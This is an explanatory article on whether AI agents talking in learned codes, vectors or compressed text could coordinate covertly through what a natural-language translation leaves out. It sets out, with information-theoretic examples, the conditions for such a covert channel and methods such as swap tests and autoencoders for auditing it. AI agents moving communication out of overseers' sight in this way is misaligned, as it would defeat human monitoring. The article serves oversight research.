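# Hidden coordination between AI agents in the parts of their messages that translation leaves out

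## What does a translation of an agent's message leave out?

An AI agent is a program, nowadays usually a large language model with access to tools, that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. Developers often assign several agents to one task. One might draft a plan, another write code and a third check it, and they send each other messages as they work. Most of these systems use English or another human language. Liu (2026) points out in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of the alternatives, that the record of these messages doubles as an audit log, since anyone can read it.

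Agents can communicate in codes they learned themselves, in lists of numbers copied from inside a model, or in text so compressed that people struggle to read it. Supervising such messages requires a natural-language translation, called the *gloss*. The *overseer* is the person or monitoring model that reads the gloss instead of the original message. A gloss nearly always contains less information than the message, and the information that nobody can recover from the gloss is the *untranslated residue*. Much of the residue may be trivial, such as rounding noise in the last digits of a number, but two agents could use it to coordinate while the overseer reads a harmless English sentence.

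### Three kinds of message

A *learned code* is a set of signals that agents develop through training or repeated interaction, with no human-written dictionary. Research on such codes grew out of a game that the philosopher David Lewis described. As *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) summarizes it, a speaker describes an object and a listener has to pick it out from several options. Signals that start out meaningless acquire a meaning because both players do better when they agree.

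*Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with a similar game. Two language-model agents look at the same picture of an invented creature, rock or artefact, and each produces a word. The round succeeds if the words match, and both agents then learn the outcome and the other's word. Each word has three syllables from a set of 45, and the software rejects any word in an English dictionary. The gloss comes from CLIP, an image-and-text model that turns both pictures and English words into vectors, which are lists of 512 numbers. A coined word's gloss is the handful of English words, out of about 3,000, whose vectors are closest to the picture's. As a made-up example, "mokiru" might have the gloss "rock, mineral, rough". Different pictures rarely shared descriptors, but a few, such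 as "rock" and "creature", applied to more than one picture. An overseer who reads only "rock" therefore cannot tell which of two rock-like things the agents mean.

Some agents send each other vectors of numbers instead of words. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes on those before it produces any text. A *hidden state* is one such list, the output of one layer of the model for one token (a word or piece of a word). In what Liu calls latent communication, the sender passes numbers like these to the receiver, which uses them directly in its own computation. For instance, the agents in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) exchange messages of four compact vectors.

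Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a vector into English. One copy of a language model writes the translation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and took the vector at the end of the line. The translation mentioned a rabbit, although the model had not yet written the second line, which ended in "rabbit". This vector was internal to one model, but a hidden state sent to another agent is the same sort of object, so the example gives a fair idea of what its translation would look like.

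The remaining kind is text written for machines. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) prompted models to write without regard for human readers and to pack meaning into abbreviations, symbols, emojis and fragments of several languages. An invented example is "mtg Tue→Thu ∵ supplier late; Ana tells client", translated as "The meeting is now on Thursday because of a supplier delay." The translation leaves out that the meeting was originally on Tuesday and that Ana will tell the client. By the researchers' measure, such text kept 99.5% of the meaning at 27.9% of the original length. In a small test with ten passages and three questions on each, university students answered less accurately from the compact version than from the original, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed accurate. Pairs of agents that used the format with each other used 39%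 to 44% fewer tokens and kept at least 96.6% of their score.

### Counting the loss in bits

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, supplies a unit for all three cases. The *entropy* of a message, H(M), measures how uncertain a reader is about which message will arrive. If message m has probability p(m), then

H(M) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

and the unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The *conditional entropy* H(M|G) is the uncertainty about the message that remains, on average, once the reader has seen the gloss G:

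H(M|G) = −Σ p(m,g) log₂ p(m|g)

This is the untranslated residue. *Mutual information*, I(M;G), is the amount by which the gloss reduces the uncertainty, H(M) − H(M|G). Moving one term across gives the split on which everything else rests:

H(M) = I(M;G) + H(M|G)

The information in the message equals the information the gloss conveys about it, I(M;G), plus the information the gloss leaves out. If the translator computes the gloss from the message by a fixed rule, all the information in the gloss comes from the message, so I(M;G) equals the entropy of the gloss, H(G).

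Suppose a warehouse has 64 bins, in eight aisles of eight. One robot sends another a signal for the bin it should visit, and all 64 signals are equally likely. The translator has eight English phrases, from "a bin in aisle 1" to "a bin in aisle 8", so each phrase covers eight signals. Before reading the translation, the overseer has log₂ 64 = 6 bits of uncertainty about the signal. Afterward, eight signals are still possible, so the translation has conveyed 3 bits and left out the remaining log₂ 8 = 3. All eight translations are true, and an overseer who checked them against the robot's movements would find no mistake.

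The loss depends on how the phrases divide up the signals as well as on how many phrases there are. If one of the eight phrases, "a bin in the main hall", covers 57 bins and each of the other seven names a single bin, the residue becomes 57/64 × log₂ 57, about 5.2 bits, and the gloss conveys only 0.8. These figures are averages. Seven signals are translated without loss, while the other 57 all get the same phrase. A translator therefore has to decide which distinctions to keep, and some methods do so by looking for the phrase that would leave a listener with the same beliefs as the original signal.

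Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* that translating a model's internal vectors into language inherently loses information. The mapping from internal state to sentence is typically many-to-one, so different states can produce the same sentence, and no receiver can recover the original state from it. This structural argument doesn't establish how many bits are lost or whether any of them matter.

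H(M|G) doesn't measure whether the details missing from the gloss matter, because it gives a difference in the last decimal place the same weight as a difference in destination. It also assumes an ideal reader who knows the code and all the probabilities. A real overseer may miss some of the information in the gloss, and a real receiver may miss some of the information in the message. The information that a reader with limited abilities can extract is called *usable information*.

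### What the translator adds

A gloss can also contain things that were never in the message. Anthropic's tool picks its words partly at random, so the same vector can produce different glosses. The uncertainty about the gloss given the message, H(G|M), is then above zero. Some of this variation is harmless rephrasing, but some is invented content. The rabbit gloss included the line "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

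The full paper on the tool, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), reports that the inventions usually fit the theme of the text but get the specifics wrong. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, a gloss might name a particular king whom the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred in the glosses of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Errors about the input text are easy to check, but claims about the model's internal reasoning are harder to verify. If a gloss mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe, it is probably a bad account of what the model was computing, but the post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call it false, because nobody can rule out that the computation involved dogs.

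Lost and invented information need separate checks, because the bit counts above don't measure whether a translation is true. If a translator always writes "aisle 1" for aisle 2 and "aisle 2" for aisle 1, the residue is still exactly 3 bits, the same as for the original translator, because a reader who knew about the swap could undo it. But the overseer now gets a false report a quarter of the time, while the original translator never wrote anything false.

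### Fifteen bits against forty thousand

A comparison in Liu's survey seems to show that the residue of a number vector could be very large. The survey gives about 15 bits for a text token and about 40,000 for a hidden state. The first figure is the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size, because a model that chooses among some 32,000 tokens conveys at most log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits with each choice. The second is the length of the vector multiplied by the number of bits a computer uses to store each entry.

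The survey's own inputs, 4,096 entries of 32 bits, would give 131,072 bits. The figure of 40,000 fits a calculation in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* by a different Zhu and Peng and their colleagues (2025), who multiply 2,560 entries by 16 bits to get 40,960, about 2,700 times the figure for a token. Using 32 bits instead of 16 doubles the result, but in practice the receiver gets much the same message, which suggests that the figure measures storage. Liu calls it "raw" capacity and warns elsewhere in the survey that a richer representation need not hold more useful information.

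The entropy of a hidden state can be far lower than the number of bits used to store it. The model computes the hidden state from the text it has processed so far. If that computation is deterministic, the hidden state cannot have more entropy than the text. After 100 tokens of at most 15 bits each, it can have at most 1,500 bits of entropy, regardless of how many numbers the vector contains or how precisely they are stored.

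The receiver's abilities set another limit. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text a language model can read out of one input vector. The researchers left the model unchanged and adjusted the vector, separately for each text, until the model reproduced the text from it. For the small model Llama-3.2-1B, the vector takes up 32,768 bits of storage. On passages from books, it reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by about 2,120 bits on average, roughly 6% of its storage size. Random strings of words gave a similar result, about 2,265 bits, so the model's knowledge of English does not explain it. The experiment did not involve agents, and its vectors came from a long search to fit in as much text as possible, unlike an agent's ordinary hidden state. Still, 2,120 bits is about 140 times the ceiling for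 a single token, so the gap between a vector and a token remains large, though much smaller than the gap in storage size.

Subtracting 15 from 40,000 also doesn't give the residue. Anthropic reports that its tool writes a gloss of hundreds of tokens for each vector. At the same generous 15 bits per token, 300 tokens could hold 4,500 bits. A fair comparison would be between the entropy of the whole message and the information about it in the whole gloss, and neither 15 nor 40,000 is an estimate of either quantity.

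### Who gets the original

What a translation leaves out can be dangerous or irrelevant, depending on whether the receiving agent gets the original message. In a *parallel translation*, the receiving agent gets the original while the overseer reads the translation. In a *forwarded translation*, the receiving agent gets only the translation, or a message that another component has rebuilt from it.

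Under parallel translation, the second warehouse robot receives all 6 bits and drives to the right bin, while the overseer learns only the aisle. Under forwarded translation, the robot also receives only the aisle and has to search eight bins. Rebuilding a full signal from the gloss would not help. If the rebuilt message M′ depends on the original M only through the gloss G, then I(M;M′) ≤ I(M;G) by the data-processing inequality. The Anthropic tool could be used for forwarded translation, since its second model rebuilds a vector from text alone. A developer could put one agent before the first model and another after the second, so that everything passing between the agents would go through English.

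Developers have reason to prefer the parallel arrangement because the receiver loses nothing. For systems that need strict auditing, Liu recommends a hybrid channel in which a short visible text supports oversight and a vector carries the detail. This is effectively parallel translation, except that the sender may write the visible text itself. Liu adds that the two parts must be bound together cryptographically and in meaning, and cites work by Brito and Baquero in which checks on the text alone missed tampering with the numbers. Cryptography can show that a text and a vector were sent together, but not that the text is a full account of the vector.

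### When the residue becomes a covert channel

A *covert channel* is a way for one agent to pass information to another without the overseer recognising it. The residue, which is what translation leaves out of a message, becomes a covert channel only if four conditions hold at once: there is a residue, the sender can control it, the original message reaches the receiver, and the receiver reads the residue.

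Residue exists when H(M|G) is above zero, which is close to certain for a short gloss of a long vector. Control is a stronger condition, because the sender must also be able to choose what the residue contains. If a parcel lies in one particular bin, the first robot has to send the signal for that bin, so it has no control over the 3 bits of residue. If eight empty bins in an aisle would serve equally well, the robot can choose freely among them and could use that choice to convey something else. The limit on how much it could convey is the channel's *capacity*, the largest number of bits per message that the channel can carry reliably. Control is less obvious with vectors than with signals from a list, because a model's hidden states follow from whatever it is computing and are not set entry by entry. Training or circumstance would have to give the sender some control over them.

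The part of a message that the translation omits always reaches the receiving agent under parallel translation, but never under forwarded translation.

To coordinate through the part of a message that translation leaves out, the receiver must respond to that part and both agents must understand it the same way. Agents can form shared conventions through practice. In the naming experiments, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues found that two agents with three pictures reached 95% consensus after about 16 rounds on average, and twenty agents with ten pictures after about 4,572. However, those agents had instructions to agree and saw each other's answers after every round. Agents trying to settle on a meaning for something their overseer does not see would not normally have that help.

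There is good evidence that designers can train a receiver to use information that words omit. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) connects a chess engine to a language model and passes on the engine's output as words, as 32 vectors, or as both. On one test of matching moves, the words-only version scored 45.0%, the vectors-only version 52.7%, and the version with both 53.3%, so the vectors held useful information that the words did not. This was not covert, since the system was designed to produce that improvement.

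Without a demonstration of that kind, the size of a message does not show how much of it the receiver uses. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, separate what a message encodes about its sender from what the receiver does with it. They let pairs of agents pass vectors while solving problems, then replaced the vectors with ones the sender had produced for a different problem. On competition mathematics, messages raised the accuracy of the smaller of two models by 15 percentage points, but 8.33 of those points remained when the message concerned the wrong problem. For the larger model, 8.13 points of a 10-point gain remained. The samples were small (60 and 40 problems) and the intervals were wide, but much of the benefit evidently came from receiving a message of the right form, even if it concerned the wrong problem. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026)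 also found no detectable benefit from the problem-specific content of relayed vectors on tasks the receiver could solve unaided.

Replacing a whole message, though, also replaces the part that a gloss conveys, so a change in the receiver's behaviour would not show that it reads the residue. A *swap test* replaces the message with another that has the same gloss, to see whether the receiver acts differently. In the warehouse, this means replacing the signal for one bin in aisle 3 with the signal for the bin next to it. The overseer reads "a bin in aisle 3" both times. If the second robot stops at a different bin, it is using information that the gloss leaves out.

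## How do methods for translating learned codes decide what to keep?

A translator's rule for choosing phrases determines which differences between signals the translation leaves out. The best-developed rule for learned codes keeps whatever would change a listener's beliefs about the speaker's situation. Newer translators don't use any record of that situation and rely instead on statistical patterns that the code shares with English.

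Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) proposed the belief rule in *Translating Neuralese*. Their agents are neural networks that learned to play cooperative games by sending each other vectors of 64 numbers. In one game, two cars that can't see each other have to reach their goals without colliding. The cars might be reporting their exact coordinates at every step or only announcing when they enter an intersection, and nobody can tell which by looking at the numbers. Nobody speaks both the code and English, but the researchers had records of agents playing with agents, and of people playing the same games with each other in English.

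### Matching beliefs

Translating a vector as the phrase people use most often in the situations where agents send it can give poor translations, as Andreas and colleagues showed in a talk on the work. People say "not sure" in many situations, so it can be the most frequent phrase for many different vectors while conveying almost nothing. People and agents may also talk about different things in the same situation. For example, a person may say "in the intersection" when an agent in the same place reports which square it is moving to.

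The belief rule compares what a listener would conclude from the vector with what a listener would conclude from the phrase. Call the speaker's state x, the listener's own observation y, and the message z. By Bayes' rule, the listener's belief is

β(z, y) = p(x | z, y) = p(z | x) p(x, y) / Σ p(z | x′) p(x′, y)

where the sum runs over all the states x′ that the speaker might be in. A state is probable if the speaker tends to send z in that state, and if the state was probable to begin with. The formula works equally well for a vector and for an English phrase, so both become lists of probabilities over the same states.

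The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one list of probabilities, Q, is from another, P:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The divergence D_KL(β(z, y) ‖ β(z′, y)) is zero when the two lists of probabilities, β(z, y) and β(z′, y), agree, and it grows as they differ. The score q(z, z′) is the average of this divergence over the situations in which speakers would use the message z and the candidate translation z′. The translator tries every phrase in its inventory and picks the one with the lowest q.

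In practice there are too many states to sum over, so the program samples some. It also needs an estimate of how likely each message is in each state. A small network learns these probabilities for the agents from their play, and another learns them for people from the transcripts.

Here is an invented case with three possible states. The scores use natural logarithms.

| | Approaching | In the intersection | Past it | Score q |
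|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief from the agent's vector | 15% | 80% | 5% | |
| Belief from "crossing now" | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.03 |
| Belief from "okay" | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.49 |
| Belief from "still waiting" | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.83 |

"Crossing now" scores best by a wide margin. "Okay" ranks above "still waiting" because the divergence heavily penalizes a phrase that makes the true state look improbable. When no phrase in the inventory fits well, the rule therefore tends to choose a vague phrase over a specific false one. That is probably the better error for an overseer, but a vague phrase leaves a large residue of untranslated meaning.

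### The hexagon

Andreas and colleagues also considered a rival rule, under which a good translation makes the listener act as it would have acted on the original. In their example, one language has a word for each of three shapes, and the other has only "few" and "many", for shapes with few or many sides. The speaker knows which shape is the target, and the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the target's size. The shape with few sides is large. Of the two shapes with many sides, the hexagon is large and the other is small.

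When translating "hexagon" into the poorer language, a rule that preserves belief picks "many", which is true but leaves the listener guessing about the size. A rule that preserves behaviour picks "few", which is false but makes the listener pull the correct lever.

The researchers chose belief because they wanted people to understand learned systems as well as cooperate with them. An overseer has the same reason to prefer it. A translator optimized for behaviour could describe the wrong shapes even if a sensible action followed every message in the log. But translating the message as "many" also has a drawback. Under parallel translation, the receiving agent gets "hexagon" and pulls the right lever, while the overseer reads "many", which is true but doesn't explain how the agent knew which lever to pull.

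### What a low score guarantees

Preserving beliefs also limits the damage to behaviour, as Andreas and colleagues proved for a simplified game. The speaker sends one message, and the listener takes one action and receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on the action and on what the two players observed. The listener is rational in the sense that it takes the action with the highest expected reward given its beliefs. If the translation has a score of at most D, then

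expected reward with the translation ≥ expected reward with the original − √(2D)

The proof begins with Pinsker's inequality, which implies that two beliefs with divergence D differ about the probability of any event by at most √(D/2) on average. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, a listener with the translated belief misjudges the expected reward of any action by at most the same amount. It may underrate the best action by √(D/2) and overrate the action it takes by √(D/2), so it loses at most 2√(D/2) = √(2D).

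The limit is loose unless D is very small. "Crossing now", with its score of 0.03, could still reduce the reward by about 0.24, a quarter of the range of rewards. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 0.1 requires a score of 0.005 or lower. If the original message leaves no doubt about the state, a reader of the translation would have to be at least 99.5% sure of it. At D = 0.5 the limit reaches 1, so the theorem no longer rules out any loss. Translating "hexagon" as "many" scores log 2, about 0.69, so the theorem sets no useful limit in the paper's example. Nor does it for the warehouse translation that named the aisle but not the bin, which would score log 8, about 2.08.

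The theorem also concerns a listener who has only the translation. It implies that an overseer relying on the translation could play the modelled game almost as well as someone with the original message. It does not limit what else a receiver with the original might do.

### Content outside the model

The belief score depends on a list of states that the researcher draws up, and the reward in the theorem depends on nothing outside that list. Information theory makes the consequence precise. Suppose the translator follows a fixed rule, the reader knows how it uses each phrase, and the listener has no observations of its own. The average score then equals I(M;X|G), which is the information about the speaker's modelled state X that the message contains and the gloss lacks. The untranslated residue is larger:

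H(M|G) = I(M;X|G) + H(M|G,X)

The added quantity, H(M|G,X), is the uncertainty about the message that remains for someone who has read the gloss and knows the speaker's modelled state. The belief score doesn't depend on this uncertainty.

Suppose the warehouse has a better translator that names the exact bin, and the robots now have 128 signals, two for each of the 64 bins. The sending robot uses one signal of the pair when its battery is more than half full and the other when it is less than half full. Each case happens half the time, whichever the bin. The researcher's list of states contains only the bins.

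Both signals for bin 12 lead to the same belief about the bin. The phrase "bin 12" therefore scores 0 for both, and the theorem guarantees that a listener with the translation loses no reward. Yet each message has a residue of 1 bit, from which the receiving robot can tell whether its partner is low on battery. If the researcher adds battery level to the list of states, the score of "bin 12" rises from 0 to 0.69 nats (1 bit), with no change to the robots or the translation. Battery level is harmless, but the arithmetic would be the same for any other fact missing from the list.

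Something similar happened in the original experiments. The agents carry a memory from one step to the next, and their messages depend on it. But to keep the computation simple, Andreas and colleagues estimated the probability of each message from the agent's current observation alone. In the driving game, that observation is the car's position and orientation, its goal and the map. If a car's message also conveyed something about an earlier moment, the method would treat the resulting variation in messages as random.

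Other methods also depend on a list that somebody has to draw up. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) groups messages by attributes of the things the agents observed, then looks for positions in the message that stay constant within a group. A position that tracked an unlisted attribute would look like noise. *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017), a follow-up to the neuralese work, also compares what messages and phrases would be true of in other possible tasks. Signals that are interchangeable in one task may differ in another, so this should expose more differences, though somebody still has to choose the tasks. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders need no list of states, because their glosses are scored in training by how well a second model can rebuild the vector from them.

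Belief matching also assumes that the translator has a record of the speaker's state, which real observers may lack. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) considers an observer who sees only part of the situation, and suggests that its methods might help decode covert languages that arise incidentally between agents.

### How much survived in the games

Andreas and colleagues tested their translations with a guessing game. A listener receives a message and two possible states, and guesses which state the speaker was in, so random guessing scores 0.50. For English messages, the listener was a "model human", a simple statistical model fitted to human data. It agreed with real people's judgments 83% of the time for colours, 77% for birds and 77% for driving.

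In the colour and bird games, the translations were roughly as informative as ordinary English but less informative than the code. They were short lists such as "magenta, hot, rose". In the colour game, agents sharing the code scored 1.00, while the model human scored 0.86 from translations and 0.83 from people's own colour words. In the bird game, the agents scored 0.95, while the model human scored 0.75 from translations and 0.77 from people's descriptions.

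Driving was much harder. Agents sharing the code scored 0.85, while the model human reading translations scored 0.57. Choosing the most frequent human phrase gave 0.45, slightly worse than chance. If mistakes are equally common in both directions, a guess between two equally likely states conveys 0.39 bits about the true state when it is right 85% of the time, and about 0.014 bits when it is right 57% of the time.

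These figures measure only usable information about one narrow question, so the difference between them isn't an estimate of the residue. A cleverer reader might have extracted more from the same phrases, but the reader's limits can't explain the whole difference, because the model human scored 0.77 when it read messages people had written for each other.

Part of the loss probably comes from the limited set of phrases the translator can choose from. Players in the human driving games could write at most three words per message, and the inventory contained only messages that occurred more than three times. The players sent a little over 2,000 messages in total, so the inventory could hold at most about 500 phrases. One phrase from that inventory can convey at most about 9 bits, however well the translator chooses. The players may also never have said what the agents were telling each other.

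The researchers also measured behaviour in the driving game. Two agents sharing the code earned an average reward of 1.93, and an agent working with a human through the translator earned 1.54. The second figure comes from translation in the opposite direction, from English into the agents' code. The researchers replayed a recorded human player's moves and gave the agent translations of that player's messages. The recorded human couldn't react to the agent, which may account for some of the lost reward.

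When the translator picked its output at random, the agent still earned a reward of 1.35, so most of the reward did not depend on getting the right message. The belief rule recovered only about a third of the gap between 1.35 and 1.93. The share of games completed was 0.71 for two agents, 0.67 with belief-based translation and 0.64 with random translation, so an overseer who judged a translator by whether the task got done would learn little about what the translator had dropped. The √(2D) limit doesn't apply to these results, since the game lasts many steps and its rewards exceed 1.

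A translator can also fail to produce content that its vocabulary covers. In UniReps' *Neural Babel*, a small student-style project on the same kind of code, a speaker network sees five objects and which of them fit a rule such as "red and circle". It sends a vector of 12 numbers to a listener network, which decides whether a given object belongs to the selection. The listener was right 99.56% of the time, but a translator trained on more than a million vectors, each labelled with its rule, reproduced the entire rule only 38.17% of the time.

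Much of that failure came from the translator itself. Only 61% of its outputs were well-formed rules, and of those, 70.81% picked out the right objects. But the vectors also seem to have contained more than the rule. Even after the project subtracted what all the vectors had in common, vectors for the same rule were only moderately similar to each other. The remaining differences might reflect the particular objects or how many the speaker had to select. The translator could not have reported such information because its 13 words could only state rules.

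### Translating without a record of situations

An overseer may be able to translate messages in a learned code without any record of what the agents were looking at, because languages that describe similar things have similar patterns. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with Welsh and English sentences about which sea creatures eat which. Only one Welsh word, "siarc", occurs twice in a single sentence, and only "sharks" does so in English, so the two words probably mean the same thing. A translator can then match the other words one by one.

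Their theory starts from a set of candidate translators and a language model that assigns a probability to any English text. The method picks the candidate whose translations are, taken together, the most probable. For languages that describe relations between things, as in the example, the share of wrong translations is at most on the order of

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

Here n is the number of things English can name, r is the number the unknown language can name, and d is the average number of known relations per thing. The overlap between what the two languages describe is α, and m is the number of sentences available. Collecting more sentences shrinks the term that contains m but doesn't change the term log n / (α²d), which is small only if the languages are rich (large d) or have a lot in common (large α). Goldwasser and colleagues derived this result for randomly generated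 toy languages, so it is more a guide to which factors matter than a prediction.

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried the idea on agents. A Sender network looks at a photograph and sends six symbols from a set of 64. A Receiver network has to pick out the photograph from ten. The researchers recorded the messages and trained a translation model on them in three steps:

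1. The model learns English from a large body of text.
2. It continues training on the agents' messages and on English image captions, so that it represents both languages in the same internal space.
3. It alternates between two exercises. In denoising, it restores sentences after the program has shuffled, dropped or blanked some of the words. In back-translation, it translates a sentence into the other language and back, and learns to recover the original.

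The model never receives a message paired with its caption. But the choice of English text helps it substantially, because the captions describe the same collection of photographs that the agents saw. An overseer who suspected that agents were discussing something unexpected would not have a matching collection of English sentences about it.

Levy and colleagues varied the nine wrong photographs, called distractors. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a text's word sequences match those of a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100. As the reference, they used whichever of five human captions matched best.

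| Game | Distractors for a photograph of a giraffe | Receiver's accuracy | Message entropy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-category | One from each of nine other categories | 78.4% | 7.7 | 9.21 |
| Category | Other photographs with giraffes | 70.5% | 6.8 | 7.41 |
| Random | Any photographs | 80.2% | 7.8 | 6.85 |
| Supercategory | Photographs with animals | 77.4% | 9.3 | 6.08 |
| Untrained agents | | 13.6% | 14.3 | 0.07 |

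Scores below 10 are poor for ordinary machine translation, but captions are a harsh test because many sentences can describe one photograph. The same system scored 5.65 when it translated Chinese captions from a smaller collection into English. It also rendered two zebras strolling on grassland as a herd of elephants. The comparison with agents that had never learned to cooperate is more informative. Their messages scored almost nothing, so the translator was recovering real information from the trained agents' messages.

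The researchers conclude that semantic diversity makes a code easier to translate. When the distractors come from many different categories, the agents do best by signalling what kind of thing is in the picture, which English captions also mention. The inter-category result fits this explanation well, but the other results fit it less well. Random distractors are diverse too, yet that game scored no better than the category game, in which every photograph contains the same kind of object. The scores come from only three codes per game, and the difference between those two games is within the margin of error.

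Levy and colleagues suggest that translation quality also depends on how predictable the messages are. In the category game, the agents used fewer symbols and more predictable messages, which are easier to translate. The supercategory game produced the most varied messages and the worst translations. The researchers guess that agents in the category game signalled low-level features such as camera angle, background and the size of the object. If so, because captions rarely mention camera angle, the translator could get a respectable score by writing "a giraffe in a field" while omitting the feature that the Receiver used to choose between ten giraffes.

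A related test suggests that the codes don't follow human categories closely. The researchers took photographs with only one labelled kind of object and checked which of 12 broad groups, such as animals or vehicles, each message stood for. Only 23% of messages had more than 90% of their photographs in a single group. Agents sometimes used the same message for photographs with no visible similarity and still succeeded at the game.

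### What fluent English shows

Translations from such a system read like captions because the model learned to write captions, and they can get details wrong. Levy and colleagues published one that reads "A person in a blue shirt is holding a cell phone" for a photograph of a man in a black shirt, and another that describes a woman on a tennis court as a man. They selected both from their thousand best-scoring translations.

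A detailed translation can also make a message seem to contain more information than it did. The entropies in the table must be in bits, because in natural-logarithm units the figure for untrained agents would require more distinct messages than there are photographs. An entropy of 7.7 bits corresponds to about 200 equally likely messages. The translator chooses its words by a fixed rule, so its sentences can't convey more than 7.7 bits, even if each one specifies a person, a garment, a colour and an object. Some of those details must come from the model's knowledge of what captions usually contain. Levy and colleagues saw this when a translation ended with "and a mouse" although the photograph showed no mouse.

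A translation can include invented details and still leave only a small residue, just as swapping aisles 1 and 2 in the warehouse glosses added nothing to the residue. Back-translation rewards the model for keeping different messages distinguishable in English, whether or not the words that distinguish them are true. For example, "blue shirt" and "black shirt" might consistently mark two messages that differ in camera angle. An overseer who took the translations literally would then learn something false about the shirts and nothing about the angle. Goldwasser and colleagues' main theory assumes that the translator gives each message a different translation, so the translator can mistranslate messages but never omit anything.

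*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) offers theoretical arguments and early experiments suggesting that, for sufficiently complex languages, an overseer may be able to detect problems in a translation from the English alone, without observing or interacting with the speakers. This check makes sense for catching invented content, since a translator that makes things up will tend to produce passages that don't hang together. But it can miss omissions, because a translation that leaves things out can still be coherent, as a log of the first warehouse translator's output would be, even though it gives the aisle in every line but never the bin.

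A translator could flag its own omissions. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a mermaid fluent in English and in the communication of sperm whales, who hears the whales discuss their sonar sense. English may have no words for the details, so the mermaid writes "something about echolocation". This translation loses nearly everything the whales said, but it shows the reader that something is missing and what it was about. The caption-based training doesn't encourage such an answer, because image captions don't contain phrases like "some further detail about the lighting". A translator that learned from them will write a caption that looks complete.

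*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) proposes showing a language model examples of agents' behaviour alongside the state of their environment and asking it to describe the code. For more complex systems, it proposes training a model on the agents' message stream and then aligning it with human language. Larger models will presumably write more convincing English, but that would not by itself show whether their translations left less out.

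Levy and colleagues leave a more direct test to future work. Researchers would translate each message into English and back into the code, then give the result to the Receiver. If the Receiver still picked the right photograph, the English must have preserved what it needed for that choice, though the words might still be false. If its accuracy fell, the size of the drop would measure how much the round trip had lost, and no one would need to list in advance what the agents might be talking about. Doing this to every message while the agents work would amount to forwarded translation.

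## How much of a message made of numbers survives in English?

Levy and colleagues suggested testing a translation by turning it back into the original code. Anthropic trains its natural language autoencoder, the tool behind the rabbit gloss, in much the same way. An autoencoder compresses an input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version, which in this case is English text. A score measures how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original. The score is useful, but it doesn't count the bits that got through or measure what a person learns from the text.

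### Into English and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start from a language model whose activations they want to read, and leave that model unchanged. They make two more copies of it:

- The *verbalizer* writes the gloss. Its prompt asks for a description, with the vector in place of one of the prompt's tokens. It writes four or five short passages, up to about 500 tokens in all.
- The *reconstructor* rebuilds the vector from the gloss. A learned formula converts its own activation at the end of the text into a guess at the original.

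In the main tests on Claude models, the vectors came from a layer two-thirds of the way through. The researchers scaled every vector to length 1. The training then minimizes the average squared distance between the original vector h and the rebuilt one:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here z is the gloss, AR(z) is the reconstructor's output, and E is the average over many vectors and the glosses the verbalizer writes for them.

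The two copies learn differently. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with each step moving its output a little closer to h. The verbalizer chooses words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts, so it learns by reinforcement. In the versions for open models, it writes several glosses of the same vector, each gloss gets a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖², and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Neither procedure rewards a gloss for being true or readable, though a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from how it wrote at the start of this stage.

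The verbalizer's first descriptions therefore matter. A language model that has never been given an activation in place of a word describes it with nonsense, so the researchers began with a round of imitation called a *warm start*. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would use there to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce Claude's answer from the vector at the cut, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. Claude was given the text but not the vector, so its answers were guesses about the model's features.

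The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

The vector h̄ is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that always returned h̄, whatever the gloss, would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If the average squared distance from the activations was 0.5 to h̄ and 0.15 to the rebuilt vectors, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

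The warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### One model's vectors

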